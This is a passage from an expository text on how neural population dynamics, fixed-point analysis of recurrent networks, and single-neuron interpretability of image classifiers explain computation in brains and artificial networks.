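Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of population activity. Suppose that, relative to their averages, one neuron's firing rate follows cos *t* and another's follows sin *t*, so the second peaks a quarter of a cycle later. Plotted against each other, the two rates trace a circle. This can happen because each neuron drives the other, as in the equations for rotation, or because an outside source drives both neurons, with no connection between them.

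Vyas and colleagues reply that a fixed sequence does not describe the real neurons well. Many neurons have several peaks of activity, or peak at different times for different reaches. Vyas and colleagues also point out that the supplementary motor area, which sends signals to the motor cortex, has similarly complicated responses without rotations.

Vyas and colleagues also cite a statistical control that Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham published in 2017. It generates random datasets that preserve the correlations across neurons, times and conditions in a recording but are otherwise as random as possible. If the real activity rotates more than the random activity, those correlations alone cannot explain the rotation. They report that the motor cortex passes this test, which is a good answer to the worry that smooth, correlated data will always seem to rotate. The test answers Lebedev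 less well, because the random data do not preserve the order in which particular neurons fire, so a genuine sequence might also pass.

Other researchers accept the rotations but propose different causes. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes them to waves of activity that spread across the cortex, which would make neurons reach peak activity one after another. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in the motor and somatosensory cortex when experimenters pushed a monkey's arm and the animal corrected its posture. Those rotations may depend on a loop that includes the limb and its sensory nerves. During reaching, the hand does not move for about the first 150 milliseconds of the rotations, so feedback from the moving arm cannot explain that period, but input from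 other brain areas could. Vyas and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues in which the cortex needed continuous input from the thalamus to generate the pattern for a skilled movement. The rotations are real features of the recordings, but nobody has shown that the motor cortex generates them by itself.

### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

Researchers cannot read **F** from a brain, but they can read it exactly from a recurrent neural network, an artificial network whose units feed back to one another. They can train one on an animal's task without specifying how to solve it, then work out what it learned. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, do this by searching for states where

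*q*(**x**) = ½|**F**(**x**)|²

is as small as possible. The quantity *q* is half the squared speed of the activity, so it is zero only at a fixed point. Their method starts from many states that the network visits during the task and follows *q* downhill from each. It can also stop at slow points, where *q* is small but not zero. Linearisation can still be useful there, because the drift is negligible over the time the task takes.

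They illustrate the method with a system of two variables:

d*x*₁/d*t* = (1 − *x*₁²)*x*₂ and d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₁/2 − *x*₂

The fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Linearising at the origin gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (½, −1). Its eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. At each of the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so these are attractors. A state that begins near the origin usually ends at one of the attractors, and a small initial difference can decide which. Running the equations forward finds the attractors but almost never the saddle, whereas minimising *q* can find all three.

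Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. They searched from 600 starting states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each possible memory, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network used the saddles, they increased the size of a pulse meant to flip one bit. Larger pulses brought the activity closer to a saddle before it fell back, until one was large enough to carry it past the saddle to the new memory. Two other fixed points, each with four unstable directions, had no obvious use.

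The method also worked when the activity stayed far from any fixed point. In a network of 200 units that generated sine waves at 51 frequencies, the search found a fixed point at the centre of each oscillation. The imaginary part of each point's unstable eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency.

### Ignoring colour or ignoring motion

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used this method to propose how a brain area might ignore irrelevant evidence. They trained two monkeys on a harder version of the moving-dot task, in which the dots were also red or green. The fixation point indicated whether to judge the colour or the motion. The monkeys watched the dots for 750 milliseconds, then answered with an eye movement, and they mostly ignored the irrelevant evidence.

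The simplest explanation is that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the area that makes the decision. To test this, the experimenters recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in choosing eye movements. They recorded most of these units in separate sessions. Many units carried mixed information about the choice, the motion, the colour and the context, so they used regression to find a direction in state space for each of these four variables.

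While the monkey watched, the activity moved gradually along the choice axis. Motion and colour evidence also pushed it away from that axis, each in its own direction, whether relevant or not. Strong, irrelevant motion pushed the activity further than moderate, relevant motion did, yet only the relevant motion had much effect on the choice. A filter that weakened irrelevant signals so little seemed unable to explain the behaviour.

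The directions of the motion signal and the choice axis barely changed between contexts. This also ruled out two other explanations, in which the context turns one or the other so that they overlap only when motion is relevant. In the second monkey, however, the colour signal largely resembled the pattern for a choice, so the experimenters could not rule out a filter for colour in that animal.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received motion and colour signals at full strength in both contexts, plus an input indicating the context. Its activity reproduced the main features of the monkeys' recordings. When they searched for its fixed points, they found two approximate line attractors, one for each context. Movement along the line accumulated evidence, as in the two-unit integrator, but this network had to accumulate only the evidence relevant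 to the context.

A simplified version shows how it did this. Let *c* be the position along the line attractor and *h* the position in another direction, where activity decays:

d*c*/d*t* = *ah* and d*h*/d*t* = −*h*

As *h* decays, it changes *c*, and the context sets *a* to 1 or −1. Suppose a brief pulse of motion moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a pulse of colour moves it to (1, −1).

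| Context | Pulse | State (*c*, *h*) just after the pulse | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, *a* = 1 | Motion | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Motion, *a* = 1 | Colour | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Colour, *a* = −1 | Motion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Colour, *a* = −1 | Colour | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

Both pulses initially move the state equally far along the line. The dynamics then double the effect of the relevant pulse and cancel the effect of the irrelevant one. The final position is *c* + *ah*, where *c* and *h* are the values just after the pulse. Mante and colleagues call the direction (1, *a*) the selection vector. An input affects the final position only to the extent that it points along the selection vector, regardless of how far it initially moves the state along the line.

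In the trained network, the context input can change the dynamics without changing any connections. Near a given state, one unit's effect on another is the weight between them multiplied by the slope of the first unit's response curve. The context input moves units to steeper or flatter parts of their curves, so the same weights produce a different matrix **A**.

The network is a hypothesis about how the monkeys' brains work. William Newsome, one of the experimenters, asked in a 2013 talk whether the brain really works this way and answered "we don't know" (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, 2013). The network's activity visibly differed from the monkeys' in at least one way. The monkeys' activity had returned close to the choice axis by the time the dots disappeared, but the network's stayed away until the input ended. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional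 dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found that an early phase of steady accumulation gave way to rotation, which a single line attractor would not produce.

A later analysis weakened the case against filtering. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to the monkeys' recordings instead of training a network on the task. Context could change only the recurrent dynamics in one model and only the inputs in another. Both fitted the recordings about equally well, and much better than a model in which context could change only the starting state. In the changed-input model for the first monkey, the motion input was about 38 per cent weaker when motion was irrelevant, and the colour input about 22 per cent weaker when colour was irrelevant. Input differences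 that had looked too small to matter were enough when the inputs and dynamics could combine in the right way.

Both models explain the choice by population dynamics, but the selection happens within the prefrontal cortex in one model and at least partly in the areas that supply its input in the other. The recordings covered more than a thousand units, and the analysis followed their activity through time, but this was not enough to distinguish the two models.

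### Testing the dynamics by interfering with them

One way to test whether dynamics constrain a brain is to reward an animal for producing activity that departs from them. A brain–computer interface makes this possible by converting recorded activity into the movement of a cursor. The experimenter chooses the conversion and therefore knows which activity patterns will move the cursor correctly.

Vyas and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Patrick Sadtler and colleagues, who first measured the subspace that activity in a monkey's motor cortex normally occupied, then changed how that activity was converted into cursor movement. Suppose the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together. If the cursor's speed depends on the sum of their activity, and the experimenter reverses the cursor's direction, the monkey can succeed by using familiar patterns differently. If the speed depends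 on the difference, the monkey has to produce a new pattern. The monkeys learned changes of the first kind within hours, but had much more trouble with the second. In 2018 Matthew Golub and colleagues found that even when the monkeys learned successfully, they mostly reused earlier patterns, pairing them with different intended movements.

Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019, however, that monkeys given several days could learn to produce patterns outside the original subspace. A subspace that seems fixed during one session may therefore reflect what the animal can learn in that time.

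These experiments tested which states the activity could reach. In 2025, Oby and colleagues tested the order in which it could reach them, which bears more directly on the central claim about dynamics. They challenged monkeys to make activity in the motor cortex depart from its natural paths, including by following a path backward. The monkeys could not do it. This is difficult to explain if the paths are only a product of the analysis, since the way researchers plot the activity does not affect what a monkey can learn. The result doesn't show whether the constraint comes from connections within the motor cortex or from the inputs that drive it.

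Another test is to push the activity off its path and see whether it returns. Vyas and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues, who used light to disturb the premotor cortex of mice waiting to make a movement. The activity usually returned to the state for the planned movement. Sometimes it jumped to the state for the other movement, and the mouse then made the wrong one. A system with two attractors separated by a boundary would behave this way, whereas a signal that drifts or decays would not be expected to settle in the state for the other movement.

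The dynamics can also span more than one area. Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced the premotor cortex in mice during a similar delay. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the results. When the experimenters silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement afterward, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other. Someone who recorded only the silenced hemisphere might have attributed the recovery to its local dynamics alone.

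Some of the most direct tests of a line attractor come from the mouse hypothalamus, a deep brain region involved in drives such as aggression and mating. Amit Vinograd and colleagues (2024) studied a group of neurons whose activity resembled a line attractor while male mice watched other mice fight. Using holographic stimulation, they activated cells that contributed to movement along the line, and at other times cells that did not. The effects of stimulation along the line added up from pulse to pulse and persisted, while the effects of stimulation off the line soon faded. Similarly, in the two-unit integrator, the effect of a push along (1, 1) persists and the effect of a push along (1, −1) fades. The mice were only watching, with their heads fixed in place, so the experiment is better evidence about the dynamics than about whether moving further along the line makes a mouse attack.

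Two other studies from 2024 relate the line to behaviour. In female mice, Mengyu Liu and colleagues found activity that rose along a similar line during mating and correlated with how receptive the animal was. The line appeared and disappeared over the oestrus cycle. George Mountoufaris and colleagues disrupted the receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, two signalling chemicals, in the cells that control male aggression. The line attractor disappeared and the mice attacked less, although the cells' tuning and overall activity decreased only slightly. The cells' tuning was therefore not enough to explain the mice's aggression. The persistence of the activity also seems to depend on slow chemical signals, which a diagram of the cells' connections would leave out.

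## Do population descriptions explain behaviour, or must wiring do it?

Pushing neural activity along the line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus has a lasting effect. The attractor could explain this, and so could the connections and chemical signals that maintain the attractor. Both explanations can be true, so the dispute is about which an account of behaviour should give first. In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neurologist John Krakauer argued that explanations of cognition should put the population first.

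### The argument for putting populations first

Barack and Krakauer rank the things an explanation mentions by level. When a ball breaks a window, the ball's speed and the glass's brittleness are first-level explainers of the break. The throw explains the speed, and the glass's molecular structure explains the brittleness, so the throw and the molecular structure are second-level explainers of the break. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist who traced the pathways of reflexes, the first-level explainers of cognition are neurons and their connections. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, the first-level explainers are spaces of population activity, and neurons and their connections are second-level explainers.

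The two accounts explain the moving-dot task differently. In the Sherringtonian account, MT cells tuned to rightward and leftward motion send signals to LIP. A cell in LIP adds up the difference between these signals over time, and when its firing rate reaches a threshold, the monkey looks towards the matching target. In the Hopfieldian account, an MT cell matters only because it helps to place the population's state at a point that represents the motion, and the decision is a movement of the population's state. Many LIP cells do not accumulate evidence individually, but a running total appears when their activity is combined.

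Barack and Krakauer's argument for the Hopfieldian view has roughly these steps:

1. Cognition is computation over representations, which are about something and can occur without it, as when someone plans a flight with no aeroplane in sight.
2. On the Sherringtonian view, only single neurons can carry such contents, and only their responses and connections can transform them.
3. Those resources are too limited for cognition.
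4. Regions of a population's state space can carry contents, and movements within or between such spaces can transform them.
5. Explanations of cognition should therefore put population spaces at the first level.

One of their examples for the third step, waving, is weak. People wave both to say hello and to call for help, and the argument is that if each meaning has its own neurons, each needs its own pathway to the arm. But cells for greeting and distress could converge on the same arm circuit. The thought that snow is white is harder to explain with individual neurons. A neuron for the whole thought would be an extreme kind of grandmother cell, but if separate neurons stand for "snow", "white" and "is", nothing represents the thought as a whole.

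This difficulty depends on the second step, which Barack and Krakauer partly undermine themselves. They allow Sherringtonians to accept population codes, as long as each neuron has a definite role in the circuit. A Sherringtonian could then say that a pattern across several cells carries the thought because of how other cells respond to it. Barack and Krakauer also object that nobody has described how a brain could compute by rapidly reconfiguring its connections. The trained network of Mante and colleagues comes close to this, since the context input changes how strongly its units affect one another without changing any weight.

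They support the fourth step by pointing out that any circuit's activity can be described as a point moving through a state space, while some systems may have no useful neuron-by-neuron description. This makes the Hopfieldian vocabulary more general, but being able to describe every circuit this way does not explain how a particular one works. They accept that much is missing and call for a new theory of how movements through these spaces carry out computations.

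### What one neuron can compute

Barack and Krakauer concede that a single neuron could compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. Suppose a neuron receives one input with a weight of +1 and another with a weight of −1, and fires whenever the total is more than 0.5 away from zero in either direction. The inputs cancel if both are active, so the neuron fires only when exactly one is active. Such a neuron could also tell recognition from recall in the earlier example, where two neurons fired at equal rates in one task and different rates in the other. Physiologists have observed exclusive-or in human cortical neurons, in tissue kept alive outside the body.

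Fitch describes several operations that could make this possible. Dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs, can produce their own spikes, and neighbouring inputs on a branch can reinforce each other. An inhibitory input can block excitation on its branch, in effect computing "A and not B". A neuron with one branch for "A and not B" and another for "B and not A" would compute exclusive-or. Fitch compares this local processing to an extra layer of computation between the synapses and the cell.

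Barack and Krakauer reply that this does not scale, because every such distinction would need its own dedicated circuit. Populations like the one Rigotti and colleagues studied need less circuitry, since many different readouts can share them, but that alone does not show which method a brain uses. Dendritic computation complicates both views. If a branch can compute something by itself, it is less clear why explanation should stop at the whole neuron, and a state space with one firing rate per neuron leaves out part of what the cells are doing.

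### Grid cells

Barack and Krakauer argue that the population comes first even for grid cells, which look like a clear case of representation by single neurons. Each grid cell in a rat's entorhinal cortex fires whenever the rat reaches any corner of an imaginary grid of triangles covering the floor. In their view, this firing pattern results from a certain neural space that the brain develops when it learns to keep track of position.

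Recordings give population descriptions some support. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) describes a study of grid cells in moving and sleeping rats. In a group of cells whose grids have the same spacing, the population returns to the same state when the rat moves one grid period in either of two directions. The population's states therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. When the rats moved to a different enclosure, the grids of individual cells became distorted, but each cell still fired at the same place on the torus. The torus also persisted during sleep, when there was no position to track. A cell's firing was thus tied more consistently to the activity of the other cells than to the rat's location.

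Langdon and colleagues take this rigidity as a sign that the torus comes from connections between the cells. In artificial networks trained to track position, the connections of any one unit looked disorderly. But when researchers sorted the units by where they fired and averaged over many of them, they found that units excited near neighbours and inhibited the rest. Hand-built models of grid cells had used the same pattern. Nobody has yet mapped the corresponding connections in a rat.

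### What a mechanism requires

*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* requires an explanation to describe a mechanism, which is a set of parts whose organised interactions produce the phenomenon. The description must include both an algorithm and the parts that carry it out, so a path through state space is not enough by itself. In computer memory, for example, the algorithm stores symbols at addresses and reads or overwrites them, and transistors carry it out by switching on and off. A description can predict behaviour well without explaining what produces it, just as a speedometer's needle predicts a car's speed very well but does nothing to move the car.

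The same standard rules out much of what neuroscientists offer in support of the neuron doctrine. A list of neurons and synapses with no algorithm does not describe a mechanism. Evidence that a group of cells causes a behaviour doesn't describe one either, and may only show where to look for the mechanism. We can test whether someone understands a mechanism by asking them to predict what would happen if its parts were different.

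This is a problem for the strong dynamical view, which treats such paths as complete explanations, but not for the weak one. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* makes a similar distinction between using manifolds to summarise correlated activity and using them to reveal more fundamental dynamics. The strong view is most plausible when a population variable obeys its own law, so that one can predict its future without knowing each neuron's state. Some kinds of wiring guarantee such a law.

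### Many wirings, one equation

Suppose a network of *N* units follows the same kind of equation as the two-unit integrator:

d**x**/d*t* = −**x** + **Wx**, with **W** = **mn**ᵀ/*N*

The connection from unit *j* to unit *i* is then *mᵢnⱼ*/*N*. The number *nⱼ* sets how strongly unit *j* affects the others, and *mᵢ* sets how strongly unit *i* responds to them. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Let *κ* be the projection of the activity onto **n**, divided by *N*:

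*κ* = **n**ᵀ**x**/*N*

Since **Wx** = **m**(**n**ᵀ**x**)/*N* = *κ***m**, the equation for the network becomes

d**x**/d*t* = −**x** + *κ***m**

Multiplying both sides by **n**ᵀ/*N* gives

d*κ*/d*t* = −*κ* + *κ*(**n**ᵀ**m**/*N*) = (*s* − 1)*κ*

where *s* = **m**ᵀ**n**/*N* is the overlap of the two vectors. The separate activities have dropped out. If *s* is less than 1, *κ* fades. If *s* equals 1, *κ* persists, and if *s* is greater than 1, *κ* grows. An outside input **u** adds **n**ᵀ**u**/*N* to the right-hand side, so it affects *κ* only to the extent that it lies along **n**.

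In a network of 1,000 units, **m** and **n** contain 2,000 numbers, and the overlap fixes only one combination of them, so very different networks can have the same equation for *κ*. The table shows three networks of two units, all with **n** = (1, 1) and an overlap of 1. The first is the two-unit integrator. Negative activity means activity below a resting level.

| **m** | Weights onto unit 1 (from units 1 and 2) | Weights onto unit 2 (from units 1 and 2) | Activity after inputs totalling 2 | Unit 1 if unit 2 is then held at zero |
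|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 1) | Fades |
| (2, 0) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | (2, 0) | Stays at 2 |
| (3, −1) | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | (3, −1) | Grows |

If the units are left alone, all three networks add up their input and hold the total, and the same equation explains why. This favours the Hopfieldians, because the differences in wiring do not matter to the computation. But the effect of silencing unit 2, shown in the last column, does depend on the wiring, and someone who knew only the equation for *κ* could not predict it.

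Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied more realistic networks, with random connections added to the rank-one part and units whose output levels off. When the overlap is large enough and the random connections are not too strong, such a network has two stable states, so it can remember a choice. In a simulation of 3,500 units, a step of input raised the activity of some units, lowered that of others, and made others rise and fall in turn, but on average the population's path stayed on a plane defined by **m** and the input. Simple wiring can produce the confusing single-cell responses that led many physiologists to study populations.

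Inferring simple wiring from low-dimensional activity is riskier than the reverse. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports that networks trained on a standard set of tasks had roughly two- or three-dimensional activity, apparently because the tasks required little more than remembering an angle.

### When single neurons matter to the equation

In a linear network, nothing about the dynamics depends on which directions in state space happen to be single neurons. If a matrix **R** rotates the whole space, **m** becomes **Rm** and **n** becomes **Rn**. Their overlap is unchanged, because rotations preserve lengths and angles:

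(**Rm**)ᵀ(**Rn**) = **m**ᵀ**R**ᵀ**Rn** = **m**ᵀ**n**

Each unit now has different connections, but *κ* behaves exactly as before.

This generally fails when each unit has its own nonlinearity. Suppose each unit sends out the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of its activity, which levels off at 1 and −1:

d**x**/d*t* = −**x** + **W** tanh(**x**)

In a network of two units with **m** = (1, 1) and **n** = (2, 2), the overlap is 2 and every weight is 1. Each unit settles where *x* = 2 tanh(*x*), which gives stable states at about (1.92, 1.92) and (−1.92, −1.92), both 2.71 from the origin. Rotating **m** and **n** by 45 degrees turns them into (√2, 0) and (2√2, 0). The overlap is still 2, but the only connection is from unit 1 to itself, with a weight of 2. The stable states are then at about (1.92, 0) and (−1.92, 0), both 1.92 from the origin.

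The network still has two stable states, because the overlap determines whether small activity grows. Their distance from the origin depends on how the units share the activity, since each unit's output levels off separately. The nonlinearity makes the axes of single neurons special, or "privileged". Swapping two identical units changes nothing, though, and in a very large network most rotations make little difference if the entries of **m** and **n** look like random draws from a bell curve.

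*Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) argues that the shape of the nonlinearity also biases which circuits emerge from training.

### The fly's compass

The fruit fly's sense of direction is the best case of a population description and a wiring diagram that fit together. In the 1990s, theorists had proposed a ring attractor for head direction. In this model, the cells form a ring, and each fires most when the animal faces a particular direction. Each cell excites its near neighbours, which sustains a "bump" of activity, while inhibition around the whole ring prevents a second bump from forming. Two more sets of cells move the bump when the animal turns. They receive input from the cells in the bump and send signals back to cells slightly further round the ring, clockwise for one set and anticlockwise for the other. The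 bump moves in the direction of whichever set is more active.

As Langdon and colleagues recount, physiologists later found nearly all of this in the fly. E-PG neurons form an actual ring in the ellipsoid body, and calcium imaging shows a single bump that follows the fly's heading. When experimenters used light to create a second bump, the original one disappeared. Researchers then used electron microscopy to trace the connections cell by cell. P-EN neurons in a neighbouring structure move the bump, and they have the lopsided connections that the model requires.

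This explanation of the fly's sense of direction meets the mechanist's standard, since researchers know the algorithm, the parts and what happens when someone interferes with them. It doesn't settle whether population activity or wiring comes first in the explanation. The position of the bump of neural activity explains which way the fly takes itself to be facing, and the wiring explains why there is one bump and why it moves correctly. Theorists have also had to revise the original model to include additional cell types found in the real circuit.

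Mice have a ring too, but only in state space. Their head-direction cells are scattered across several brain areas, and some prefer more than one direction. These cells also seem to lack the strong mutual excitation in the original model, and simulations show that structured inhibition can produce a ring without it. The ring of states alone therefore doesn't show which kind of wiring produced it.

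### Finding a small circuit inside a large network

Langdon and colleagues conclude from such cases that manifolds and circuits are inseparable, and that manifolds without causal links are "only a descriptive model". But most cortical areas have neither the fly's orderly layout nor a complete wiring diagram. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, try to infer the circuit from activity instead. They assume that the activity **y** of many neurons comes from a small circuit with activity **x**:

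**y** = **Qx**

Each column of **Q** is a pattern across all the neurons, and a corresponding node in the small circuit controls how strongly that pattern appears. The nodes excite and inhibit one another, receive the task's inputs and produce its output. A computer adjusts **Q** and the connections between the nodes until the small circuit reproduces the recorded activity and performs the task.

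They tried this on an artificial network of 50 units, trained on a version of the task in which monkeys judged either colour or motion. A circuit of eight nodes accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the units' activity. Its connections were easy to interpret. The node for each context, colour or motion, inhibited the nodes for the other feature.

The inference used only the large network's activity and output, so the network's connections provided an independent test. If **W** contains the large network's connections and **w** the small circuit's, then **Q**ᵀ**WQ** should approximately equal **w**. The correlation between the two was 0.89. A connection from node *j* to node *i* in the small circuit corresponds to a rank-one pattern of connections in the large network, **qᵢqⱼ**ᵀ, where **qᵢ** and **qⱼ** are columns of **Q**. When Langdon and Engel weakened the pattern corresponding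 to the motion context's inhibition of colour, colour began to influence the network's judgements of motion, as the small circuit had predicted.

This is strong evidence about the artificial network, but it doesn't fit neatly into either Sherringtonian or Hopfieldian explanation. The small circuit has nodes, excitation and inhibition, as a Sherringtonian would expect. But the nodes aren't single neurons or even separate groups of neurons, because each unit can take part in several nodes. Langdon and Engel also found the selection vector of Mante and colleagues in their networks, and they regard it as a local, linear description of the same inhibitory circuit.

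When they applied the method to the monkey recordings of Mante and colleagues, they again found that irrelevant evidence was suppressed, whereas the original analysis had found little suppression. Both patterns are present in the data, along different directions in state space, so the question is which direction affects the choice. In the artificial network, pushing activity along the direction that best decoded motion hardly changed the choices, but an equal push along the small circuit's motion direction changed them. Nobody could repeat this test on the monkeys' recordings. Irrelevant evidence was less suppressed when the monkeys made mistakes, which fits the proposed circuit. However, the circuit's eight directions accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance in one monkey's recordings and 7 per cent in the other's.

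### Rats that solve one task differently

Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks and found suppression in all of them, although the details of the circuits differed. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, give a reason not to expect such uniformity from animals. They trained rats on a similar task with sounds. The rats heard high and low pulses from the left and right for 1.3 seconds, and had to judge either which side had more pulses or which pitch was more common.

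With a line attractor, a pulse of evidence **i** moves the final position by **s** · **i**, where **s** is the selection vector. For the rat to use a pulse when it is relevant and ignore it when it is not, this product must differ between contexts. The difference can be written exactly as

**s**ᵣ · **i**ᵣ − **s**ᵤ · **i**ᵤ = **s̄** · Δ**i** + Δ**s** · **ī**

Here *r* and *u* stand for relevant and unrelated evidence, a bar means the average over the two contexts, and Δ means the difference between them. The first term on the right comes from changes in the input and the second from changes in the dynamics. Pagan and colleagues divide changes in the input into those along the choice axis and those at right angles to it. In the simplified system with coordinates (*c*, *h*), where *c* is the position along the choice axis and *h* decays, each kind of change can solve the task alone.

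| What the context changes | **i** and **s** when relevant | **i** and **s** when irrelevant | Difference in *c* just after the pulse | Final difference in *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input along the choice axis | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Input at right angles to it | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

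If relevant and irrelevant pulses have different effects immediately, context should influence a rat's choices as much for a late pulse as for an early one. If the difference builds up gradually, context should matter less for pulses just before the decision, because the dynamics have too little time to act. The experimenters recorded from the frontal cortex of seven rats and measured how quickly the difference appeared for each type of evidence. They also measured how much the effect of context on each rat's choices depended on pulse timing. Both measures varied widely between rats. As predicted, the effect of context tended to depend less on timing when the difference appeared faster (correlation −0.73). The correlation rests on only fourteen points, one for each type of evidence in each rat, but the two measures came from different halves of the sound, which makes a spurious relation less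 likely.

This is a good example of a population-level explanation, since a property of the dynamics predicted how individual animals would weigh evidence. But the usual population plots cannot show which mixture of the three solutions an animal uses. Pagan and colleagues built artificial networks with many different mixtures, and the networks' average paths through state space all looked like those of the rats and monkeys. When they trained 1,000 networks in the ordinary way, however, most changed mainly their dynamics. Agreement among trained networks, including Langdon and Engel's 200, is therefore weak evidence that brains use the same solution.

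The solutions also differ in where the brain could select the evidence, as did the two models that fitted the monkeys' recordings. The timing measure cannot distinguish a change in dynamics from a change in input at right angles to the choice axis, because both take effect gradually. Several circuits could also produce each solution, and the recordings do not show which circuit a given rat has.

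## Can single neurons explain an artificial network?

Artificial networks are a fairer test than brains of how much single neurons can explain, because researchers can read every weight and switch off any unit.

### Curves, cats and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 much as Hubel and Wiesel had studied the cat's visual cortex. Their best-documented find was a family of curve-detecting neurons. Each responds to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

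*Zoom In* (2020) gives seven arguments that certain neurons in an image-recognition network detect curves, and physiologists would recognise several of them. Images synthesised to excite one of these neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. Drawings of curves excite it at the expected orientation. As a photograph rotates, one neuron stops firing and the neuron tuned to the next orientation starts. The other three arguments depend on reading the network's weights, whereas Hubel and Wiesel could only guess at the wiring behind their cells' tuning. Earlier detectors of lines and curves excite the neuron when they lie along its preferred curve, and later neurons for circles and spirals receive its output. Finally, someone who understands the wiring should be able to set the weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports doing this, and the handmade neurons responded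 much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

According to *Curve Detectors*, the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 have no meaningful second function, but many other neurons do. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting a subtle feature that these share, but the images synthesised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, not a blend of them. Neurons like this, called polysemantic neurons, make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between meanings.

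Olah and colleagues chose the feature as their fundamental unit, even though they proposed to trace every neuron. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, and they expected that direction to coincide with a single neuron often, but not always.

### Matching units to concepts

Three years earlier, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had found a way to label units automatically. In these networks, a unit is one filter applied at every position in an image. They used photographs in which people had marked the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wheels and colours. For each unit, they found the regions where its activity was in the top 0.5 per cent of its values. They then divided the area these regions shared with a concept's regions by the total area covered by either. If the result was above 0.04, they called the unit a detector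 of that concept. This is a lenient standard, since two regions of 100 pixels each would need to share only 8.

They then tested whether the neurons were special, or whether any direction in state space would look equally meaningful. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and repeated the matching. The rotated axes matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts, even though the rotation lost no information and a later layer could undo it. The concepts therefore lined up with the neurons more than chance would explain.

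A network may not use a unit even if the unit matches a concept. To test which units mattered, Bau, Zhu and colleagues switched them off in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's recognition of ski resorts. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

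| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result was similar for the other scenes. In a second network, which generated pictures of churches, removing 20 tree units erased more than half the area covered by trees, and the network filled in the buildings behind them. Activating 20 door units added a door to a building, but not to the sky or a tree. So door units help produce a door only when the rest of the network's activity allows one, much as a motor neuron's extra spikes move the arm only if other neurons don't cancel them.

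### Selective units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about selective units. They borrowed a selectivity index from neurophysiology:

selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

Here *μ*max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *μ*rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.8. They calculated the index for every unit they studied in three image classifiers, then set each unit's activity to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

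If a network depended mainly on its selective units, removing them should have done the most damage. In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a much larger classifier, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

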